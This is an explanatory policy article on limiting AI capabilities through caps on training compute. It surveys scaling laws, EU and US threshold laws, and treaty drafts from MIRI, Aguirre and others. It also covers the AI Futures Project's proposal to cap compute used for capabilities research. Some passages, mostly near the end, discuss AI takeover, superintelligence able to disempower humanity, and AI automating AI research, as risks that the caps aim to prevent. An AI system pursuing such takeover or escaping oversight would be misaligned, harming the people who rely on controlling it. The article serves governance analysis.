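# Capping AI Capabilities with a Single Limit, Such as a Limit on Compute

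## What a capability cap is, and why compute is the usual choice

A capability cap is a limit on how capable AI systems may become. Capability is hard to measure directly, so most proposals limit something easier to measure, usually the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. A developer who exceeded the limit would break the rule regardless of what the resulting model could do.

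Draft international treaties have included such ceilings since 2023. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. A few weeks later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), assessed the same measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Existing laws in the European Union and several American states also count training computation, but only to decide which developers must report to the authorities or test their models.

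### Capability, control parameter, cap and trigger

A capability is something a model can do in practice, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or planning a laboratory procedure. The legal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* distinguishes capability from performance, which in the technical literature means the size of a model's prediction errors. The two usually improve together, but only capability matters to someone worried about harm. A capability dimension is a kind of ability that can change separately from others. For example, a model may get much better at cyberattack while its grasp of biology or its skill at persuasion hardly improves.

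A cap bounds capability by setting a limit that nobody may exceed on one quantity, called the control parameter. (This is unrelated to a model's "parameters", which are the numbers stored inside it.) A trigger is a level above which development is still allowed but duties such as reporting or testing begin. For example, a speed limit is a cap, while the income at which a person has to file a tax return is a trigger.

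### How developers make a model, and how to count the computation

A language model is a large array of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them. The parameters start out close to random. In pre-training, the first and most general stage of training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. The model's average prediction error per token on text held back from training is called its log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss, or just loss, and a lower loss is better.

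Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards to draw out or add abilities. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program reinforces whatever led to success. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, and inference compute is the computation this takes.

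Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can perform per second. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at its full rated speed for a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

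A developer can also estimate the total without looking at any chips. For a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six comes from the arithmetic inside the network. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, so four more. (Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula takes the active parameters only.)

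Training a hypothetical dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At the A100's rated speed, that is about 190,000 chip-weeks, or about 16,000 chips running for twelve weeks. Chips in real training runs fall well short of their rated speed, so the developer would need more chips or more time.

Generating a single answer takes far less compute than training. The same model needs about two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP, and 45 billion such answers would use as much compute as the training run. A service with 300 million users who each ask five questions a day produces that many answers in a month. Over a popular model's life, inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The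 role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. A limit on training compute does not restrict the compute used for inference.

There is no agreed rule on which stages of development to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the large pre-training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model) and partly because outside firms fine-tune the same model again and again. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, include fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data. The 1% figure dates from 2024, before developers put heavy computation into reinforcement learning, so it is now a weaker reason to leave out post-training. Even a count that includes post-training can greatly understate the ability it adds, since Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that such enhancements can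 be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

### The argument for capping one quantity

The case for a cap on a single control parameter rests on three premises:

1. Capability rises with the control parameter, so that holding the parameter down holds capability down.
2. Somebody can measure the parameter before a dangerous system does harm.
3. Some authority can make developers keep to the limit.

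The argument depends on all of them. An outside regulator could do little with a perfect indicator of capability that only the developer can see, or with a fully visible quantity that doesn't track capability.

The evidence linking compute to capability comes mostly from scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's loss to its training compute, data and parameters. The simplest form is L = k × C^(−a), where L is the loss, C is training compute, and k and a are positive constants. Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−a), which is somewhat below one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed case for governing AI through its hardware, notes that this smooth improvement has held up well enough for researchers to predict performance from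 it. The improvement also helps explain why the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months in the thirteen years before the paper, far faster than chips were getting cheaper. Developers kept spending more because they kept getting better models for the money.

So scaling laws support the claim that, for a given architecture and training algorithm, more compute lowers loss by a predictable amount. A cap requires more than that in two respects.

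The step from loss to capability is much less regular than the step from compute to loss. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. They may well be right, but a regulator who cares whether a model can complete an attack also needs an all-or-nothing measure. Heim and Koessler defend the use of compute, but they call it "a very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk.

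The other difficulty is the phrase "for a given architecture and training algorithm". Methods improve, which lowers the compute needed for a given capability. This is called algorithmic progress. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, this progress is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. Analysts account for it using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods relative to a base year. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as the base year's has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25. A cap written in FLOP limits training compute, but effective compute can still rise as methods improve.

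Strictly, a compute cap requires an upper bound on the capability that anyone can get from a given amount of compute. Scaling laws describe what developers have obtained from it with the methods they had, so they are good evidence about the typical model but much weaker evidence about the best model somebody might build next year. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that regulators' reliance on scale assumed capability would come from ever-larger pre-training, just as companies were turning to inference-time reasoning.

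Compute can be estimated before training starts, whereas capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP from the planned size of the model and its training data, and has to do so anyway because so much money is at stake. EU guidelines build on this. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model meets the Act's threshold or when they expect it to, because large runs involve allocating compute in advance.

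Counting compute in advance matters because a trained model is hard to take back. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single copy runs on relatively little hardware, that thieves or insiders can steal the file of parameters, and that some dangers could arise inside the company before any release. An advance count lets the developer check whether a run will cross the limit, but not whether the limit was set correctly. If the limit was too high, the result is an overshoot, meaning that the developer creates a system above the intended capability level before anyone corrects the limit.

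### Why compute is easier to govern than the alternatives

The argument for compute is strongest on enforcement. AI development depends on data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and a cap could in principle limit any of them. Sastry and colleagues compare the four on four properties and rate only compute high on all of them.

*Detectability.* Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in one place, with enough power and cooling to run them. In 2024 a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have drawn more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling. Such buildings need permits and grid connections, and satellites can usually pick them out. But finding the building does not reveal what runs inside it, and most data centres also host ordinary computing. An operator might also hide a facility underground, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI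 supercomputer hidden this way.

Compute is *excludable*. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and while one user occupies a chip another cannot. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict. Once someone has published a method, anyone can copy it with almost no effort, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. The United States government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

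Compute can be quantified. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth, so they can work out whether a given cluster could train a model of a given size. Talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts are a poor guide to what a researcher will achieve, and civil liberties rightly restrict how far a state may monitor people or direct their work.

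A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, and it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. New entrants need many years and billions of dollars, so a handful of firms and governments can affect supply for everybody.

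These properties matter for measuring compute and enforcing a limit on it, but they don't show that capability follows compute. A regulator could have excellent control over the world's chips and still be wrong about what a developer can do with 10^25 FLOP. The properties also depend on the state of the industry, as Sastry and colleagues accept. Training spread over many smaller sites would make runs harder to detect, and rival chipmakers would make the supply chain less concentrated.

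An inspector can also use chip counts to estimate how much computing a cluster could have done in a month, but needs usage records to determine how much of it went into a particular model. The developer or its cloud provider holds those records. Heim and Koessler consider cloud providers well placed to verify usage, since they can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the model's design or the contents of its training data.

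### Existing law uses triggers

Legislators already use compute as a measure. Exceeding the "10^26 threshold" mentioned in the news, or any of the others described below, triggers requirements, though a reader could easily mistake the threshold for a cap.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider may continue training, but it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. Under guidelines of July 2025, the provider can also present evidence about the model's capabilities to show that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model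 counts as general-purpose. The Commission can revise the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, without a new law, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

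The United States no longer has a federal compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the model and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. His administration has since set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models that specifies no compute figure and leaves that to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would cover developers that train models above 10^26 operations, but Congress has not passed it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that one of the bill's two sponsors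 was reworking the text and might go ahead without the other.

The states have moved faster. California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, but the state later enacted a narrower law, SB 53, which is in force. New York followed with its RAISE Act, and Illinois with its own law in July 2026; both take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Their definitions are materially identical and include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, which concern publishing safety practices and reporting incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says it is the first state to do so. A Utah bill with the same threshold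 died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House objected to it.

One difference between a trigger and a cap is that a trigger can tolerate more error. If a harmless model crosses a trigger, its developer does some paperwork and, in the EU, can argue for an exemption, whereas a cap would prevent the model from being built. A dangerous model that stays under a trigger escapes some scrutiny, but one that stays under a cap can still be built, which defeats the cap's purpose. Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude proxy should be paired with inexpensive, reversible requirements. They recommend using compute thresholds only as an initial filter and letting closer tests of capability determine what a developer must do. A proponent of a cap therefore needs more than their argument for measuring compute.

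A cap also cannot simply reuse the thresholds in these laws. Crowell & Moring report that a handful of models already exceed 10^26 FLOP and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Under a reporting duty, that growth gives regulators more companies to supervise, but a cap at the same level would have forbidden the models that already exceed it.

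## Ceilings on the compute of a training run, and how the number is chosen

The caps on training compute in published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. Three proposals would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP at which the American state laws start to impose duties. A fourth would allow runs of up to 10^27 FLOP. The proposals also differ on what counts towards the cap, what should happen to models that already exceed it, and whether anyone may go above it.

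### Two proposals from 2023

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 that would require states to prohibit any AI system, civilian or military, above a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 FLOP and the cap, a developer could proceed only if it showed that it followed safeguards such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits.

The prohibition covers possession and use as well as development. Read literally, it would have outlawed models that companies were already running, such as GPT-4, which was well over the limit. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that exceeds people in most or all domains) regardless of compute. So a developer who reached human-level ability with 10^23 FLOP would break the treaty, but an inspector who only counted operations would not detect the violation.

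The draft has no exemptions for particular uses, such as medicine, and it is vague about which compute counts. Its thresholds refer to the compute required to "develop" a system, but its definition of compute also includes compute used to deploy and run one. States would review the cap at least once a year, and each could adopt stricter rules.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggested the same cap of 10^24 but would let a consortium of states exceed it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Only the consortium could train models above the cap, in a single, highly secure facility, and member states would require cloud providers to block such runs everywhere else. The consortium would start with models about as large as the biggest existing ones, try to build equally capable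 ones that are provably safe, and move to stronger systems only if it succeeded.

This ceiling applies only to those outside the facility. Inside it, safety depends on the consortium's own judgement about when to stop, which could still lead to an overshoot. The proposal is meant to let narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task) flourish, but a limit written purely in FLOP would also apply to a large enough narrow model. Hausenloy and colleagues justify 10^24 FLOP by the amount of compute that frontier models were using at the time. They don't discuss whether states would agree to the proposal.

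### Limits on both training and running

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2025) proposes two caps. One limits the total compute behind any AI output to 10^27 FLOP. The other limits a running AI system to 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers would have to report models that reach a hundredth of either cap (10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s).

Aguirre equates the reporting rate with roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the rate cap equals about 100,000. A cluster running at the rate cap would use up the 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, a little under four months.

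The second cap limits the rate of computation when a model runs, because even with a limit on training, a finished model can do more when its owner gives it more compute. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the rate as the compute used to produce the next output divided by the time since the previous one. For a model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on.

Aguirre picked 10^27 because it was larger than any training run up to then, so his caps would have stopped nobody in early 2025. He says that a better understanding of how capability scales might justify a higher or lower figure. He means the caps as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and accepts that some dangerous systems would fall below them. He relies on licensing and strict liability to deal with those systems. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even when it is not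 at fault. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would face the heaviest liability, but a developer could claim an exemption from it if its model stayed at or below a tenth of the caps.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of hardware controls, chip registries and trade rules that would let authorities stop any training run above a chosen threshold. The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as an example of the initial ceilings in regulatory proposals, but it argues more for the enforcement system than for that number. An expert panel would set the threshold with the help of broad capability tests, which would show when a model had matched its predecessors with less compute. The threshold would include a substantial safety margin because such tests are still imprecise.

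### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a complete draft treaty with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would administer three compute limits:

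| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Training a dense model with 20 billion parameters on about 8 trillion tokens would take 10^24 FLOP. MIRI puts the cost of such a run at around a million dollars. Reaching the 10^22 level would take 16 H100s about a week at their rated speed, which is more compute than a hobbyist would use by accident.

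Before starting a run, a developer in the monitored band would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, on site. The run could use only methods on an approved list, to keep out newly invented ones. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

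In the draft, a "training run" is any process that changes a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Running a finished model or writing better prompts for it doesn't count. Chips can work with more or less precise numbers, so the draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. An operation on less precise numbers therefore still counts as one, and a developer can't lower its total by changing formats.

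The 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training is meant for models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues think it is impossible to stop people from using those models but feasible to stop them from making large changes. Under the limit, owners could keep using their models and adapt them moderately. However, the draft defines post-training as any training after pre-training, so the limit would also apply to new models, although the commentary says it is for existing ones.

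Exceptions are possible for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These could include supervised runs above 10^24, or a presumption of approval in the monitored band. But the draft presumes that any unauthorised training beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so a prosecutor would have to prove only the amount of compute, not what the developer meant to build.

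Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, they would reach the post-training limit in only 73 days at their rated speed, or about five months at half that speed. Someone could therefore modify an existing model in a prohibited way on unmonitored hardware.

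### Why inherited compute has to count

Developers rarely train a model from scratch. They continue training a saved model, fine-tune one that another company released, or use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. If only the latest run counted, a developer could get past any cap by working in stages. Suppose that under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a company trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, saves it, and later trains it with another 8 × 10^23. Neither run exceeds the cap, but the model's training has used 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

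Distillation is harder to handle because the small model contains none of the large one's parameters. For example, a "teacher" model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could generate the training text for a "student" model that takes only 10^23 FLOP to train. The student would gain some of the teacher's ability, but a regulator who looked only at the student's training run would see a tenth of the compute the cap allows.

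Aguirre's accounting rule is meant to close both routes. It counts every computation that could have changed the model's output if its result had been different. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used for the original model, for the fine-tuning and for preparing the fine-tuning data. A distilled model's total includes its teacher's compute, so the student in the example has a total of 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times the limit. The count goes back through earlier models until a person significantly changed the input. It excludes trial models that a developer trains and then discards based on human judgement.

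The rule is clear for a model with one known teacher, but much less clear for a model trained on the open web, which now contains a lot of text that other models wrote. Taken literally, the rule would count the compute of every chatbot whose output was in the model's training data toward its total. The exception for human changes helps where people have edited the text, but someone still has to decide which changes are significant across billions of pages.

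Hardware could eventually do some of the work of tracking a training run's compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a design in which a secure processor attaches a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording the compute that went into it, and later processors add to that receipt. An auditor could then trace the total back to the random numbers from which training began. These processors do not exist yet and would take several years to develop.

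Full inheritance would also block any further training of old models that already exceed the cap. Under a 10^24 FLOP cap, for example, the owner of a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could not even fine-tune it to refuse dangerous requests. MIRI's separate post-training limit avoids this by counting only new compute, but it also allows the strongest existing models to be improved with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training.

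MIRI's definitions also apply to each run separately and don't specify how to add up several runs on one model. Twelve runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP would together exceed the post-training limit, but each would stay below the reporting threshold. Any final version would need a rule for combining runs. The draft instead relies on supervision to address distillation. Inspectors would see the training data of every monitored run and check the methods used, including data generation.

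### How MIRI arrived at 10^24

MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but settles for limiting compute because a developer can count it before a model exists. The aim is to allow the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. Ideally the cap would sit just below the point where danger begins, since setting it too low gives up a great deal of value and setting it too high could be disastrous.

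Nobody knows where that point is. Scaling laws can't be used to find it, because they predict a model's loss rather than its abilities and hold only for fixed methods and data. MIRI describes its choice as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins. A second gamble, at the lower level, is that illicit research after the agreement begins will not make 10^22 FLOP enough to train one.

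Existing models are the best evidence for where to set the cap, because people have built and used them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI estimates about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, its successor, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but a common outside estimate is about 2 × 10^25. The cap is a third to a fifth of the figures for the first three models, and about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. MIRI judged even the frontier models of late 2025 not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, so a cap well below them seemed safe with the methods of that time.

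The cap is less strict than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the MIRI agreement in November 2025. Over those 32 months, the trend would cut the compute needed by a factor of roughly nineteen, from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 to about 10^24. If the average trend applies, a developer in late 2025 could have matched the original GPT-4 without exceeding the cap. By the same reasoning, the 10^24 in MIRI's draft is about nine times more permissive than the same figure in the 2023 proposals.

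MIRI expected any agreement to take one or two years to come into force, during which training methods would become another three to nine times more efficient. A run at the cap would then be equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods, a range that includes DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B and extends somewhat beyond them. Most of the apparent safety margin therefore only compensates for the delay. MIRI also suspected, from more recent data, that efficiency was improving considerably faster than threefold a year, in which case the margin allowed for delay is too small.

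After the agreement starts, the margin depends on stopping algorithmic progress, so the draft bans research that would make AI training more efficient. Without the ban, the cap would in effect loosen by a factor of three every year. The drafters worry more about sudden advances than about the steady trend, because sudden advances would give little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

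Another reason for a low figure is that strong models might already be close to having some dangerous abilities. When MIRI wrote, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI was planning an automated AI researcher for March 2028. MIRI is especially concerned about AI that can do AI research, because a ban on research would be much harder for inspectors to enforce if such systems became widespread.

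Some considerations favour a higher cap, such as ease of detection: inspectors would notice a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips far more easily than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. MIRI accepted this but gave it little weight. It tried to limit the burden on harmless activity mostly through other parts of its design, which included a monitored threshold above what ordinary users need, exceptions for specific applications, and continued use of old models.

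The right limit also depends on the purpose of the agreement. Someone worried mainly about job losses might want no model ever to exceed today's, since small improvements could matter. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, which in principle would allow a limit above today's frontier. It proposes one below the frontier because it doesn't know how high the limit could be and still prevent superintelligence.

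### An illustration: from probabilities and costs to a cap

MIRI's explanation contains no explicit probabilities. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how a cap could be chosen from beliefs about the amount of compute at which danger begins and a judgement about how bad it would be to set the cap too high or too low.

Suppose officials assign these chances to the training compute at which models become dangerous: 2% for 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, 8% for 10^24 to 10^25, 20% for 10^25 to 10^26, 30% for 10^26 to 10^27, and 40% for 10^27 to 10^28. For simplicity, they consider only powers of ten as caps and assume that someone will train models up to the cap they choose.

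If the cap is too low, the world loses the benefits of models that would have been safe. Let this cost one unit for each full factor of ten between the cap and the bottom of the range where danger begins. If the cap is too high, somebody builds a dangerous model, at a cost of D units. Then

expected cost = D × (chance that danger begins below the cap) + (average number of safe factors of ten lost).

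Take a cap of 10^24 and let D be 20. There is a 2% chance that danger begins below the cap, which contributes 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. The average loss of safe compute is 0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 = 2.0. The expected cost is 2.4 units. The same calculation for other caps and other values of D gives:

| Cap (FLOP) | Chance that danger begins below it | Safe factors of ten lost, on average | Expected cost, D = 5 | Expected cost, D = 20 | Expected cost, D = 100 |
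|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0% | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| 10^24 | 2% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 10^25 | 10% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 11.1 |
| 10^26 | 30% | 0.4 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 30.4 |
| 10^27 | 60% | 0 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 60.0 |

With D = 20, the best choice is 10^24, and it remains the best of these caps as long as a disaster is between about 11 and 49 times as bad as losing one factor of ten. If a disaster is five times as bad, the best cap is 10^25, and if it is a hundred times as bad, the best cap is 10^23. Officials who agree completely about the technology can therefore choose caps that differ by a factor of 100 because they disagree about how bad a disaster would be.

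Delay also lowers the appropriate cap. If methods improve threefold each year, the compute at which danger begins falls by a factor of nine in two years, which is nearly one row of the table. Officials who kept D at 20 would then want a cap near 10^23.

Anyone who thinks the disaster in question is human extinction will choose a D far above 100. The cap then falls to whatever level makes the chance of danger practically zero. That level depends almost entirely on the estimate for the smallest dangerous run, where experts have the least evidence, and hardly at all on the middle of the distribution, where most of the probability lies. This helps explain why existing models are so important to MIRI's choice. Models above 10^24 FLOP that have done no catastrophic harm are evidence that danger did not begin below that level with the methods used to train them, whatever one believes about larger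 runs.

This simplified calculation assumes that everyone obeys the cap, that a disaster would be equally bad however far the cap is set above the safe level, and that compute determines how dangerous a system is. Setting the cap too low would also carry some risk of disaster if it drove developers to countries outside the agreement.

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

A critic might say that nothing in particular happens at 10^24 FLOP, and that a treaty with such large consequences should not depend on a round number. MIRI mostly concedes that the number is not special. Scher and colleagues call their figures a best guess, to be "treated only as guesses" until further study, and MIRI says it is not committed to them. The agreement would let the technical body change the thresholds.

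The reply to the second part is an analogy. A driver in thick fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, but has almost no idea how far away it is, should brake hard. On this view, not knowing where danger begins is a reason to set a low cap now, rather than let training runs keep growing until someone finds a well-founded number.

The analogy supports a low cap, but it doesn't justify choosing 10^24 over 10^23 or 5 × 10^24. That choice rests on the existing models and the allowance for delay, which only narrow it to a range of about a factor of ten. The argument also assumes that there is a cliff. Someone who doubts that larger training runs lead to catastrophe, or who expects the danger to grow gradually and visibly, will see less reason for a low cap.

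Treaties have used round numbers before, as Scher and colleagues point out. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and a numerical limit avoids arguments over what vaguer language means. A cap below what already exists also has a precedent, since the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits on warships that forced the signatories to scrap dozens of large ships. These cases show that states can agree on a somewhat arbitrary figure and abide by it. But explosive yield and warship tonnage measured what worried the negotiators much more directly than FLOP measures a model's abilities.

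### A ban without a compute figure

Legislators can define the prohibited system by its abilities instead of choosing a number. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did so in the bill they unveiled on 23 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

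In Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill's definition of superintelligence contains no compute figure. A system qualifies if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quoted narrower wording on the day of the launch. That version requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains, so one that only equalled people would not meet that part of the definition.

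This kind of definition describes the danger much more directly than 10^24 FLOP does, and it doesn't go out of date when methods improve. But a prosecutor couldn't show that a system exceeds human performance in most domains until somebody had built it. For the temporary pause, somebody has to decide before then which systems count as the most advanced, and training compute is an obvious candidate for the boundary.

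The bill is unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control. Common Dreams reported that Casar was still promoting it on 30 November, when he responded to a proposal for slower development from Anthropic's chief executive by again calling for a ban.

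## Limits on research compute and on chip speed

Besides large training runs, AI developers run large numbers of smaller experiments to find better methods and data, and many of these would stay below the ceilings described so far. MIRI's draft treaty would ban research that makes training more efficient. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would instead limit the share of a company's computing that goes into such research. Engineers at Princeton University have worked on a different quantity, the speed at which a chip can run an AI model.

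### A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the AI Futures Project's proposal in November 2026. Companies would log all their computing in GPU-hours (one hour of work by one AI chip), with an hour on a fast chip counting for more than an hour on a slow one. They would regularly publish a breakdown, which an outside auditor would verify, and would move compute from capabilities research to other uses. The proposal includes this example:

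| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company also trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers (programs that watch for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle (spare machines, downtime, new racks) | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic counts towards capabilities if the company later trains on it, so the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%.

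The definition of capabilities compute broadly covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, training stronger models, and any internal use of AI systems to support these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition and that many edge cases exist. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use compute on the permitted side for work that greatly increases capabilities.

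The starting figure in the example is realistic. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% went to serving paying customers. The research figure probably includes safety work, so it doesn't match the example exactly. Anthropic also told investors that customers want more compute than it has available, which suggests that paying customers would use chips taken from research.

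### The estimate of a year's delay

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI and progress speeds up sharply. They consider a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to put something more durable in place, such as MIRI's agreement or the AI Futures Project's own plan for international limits. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

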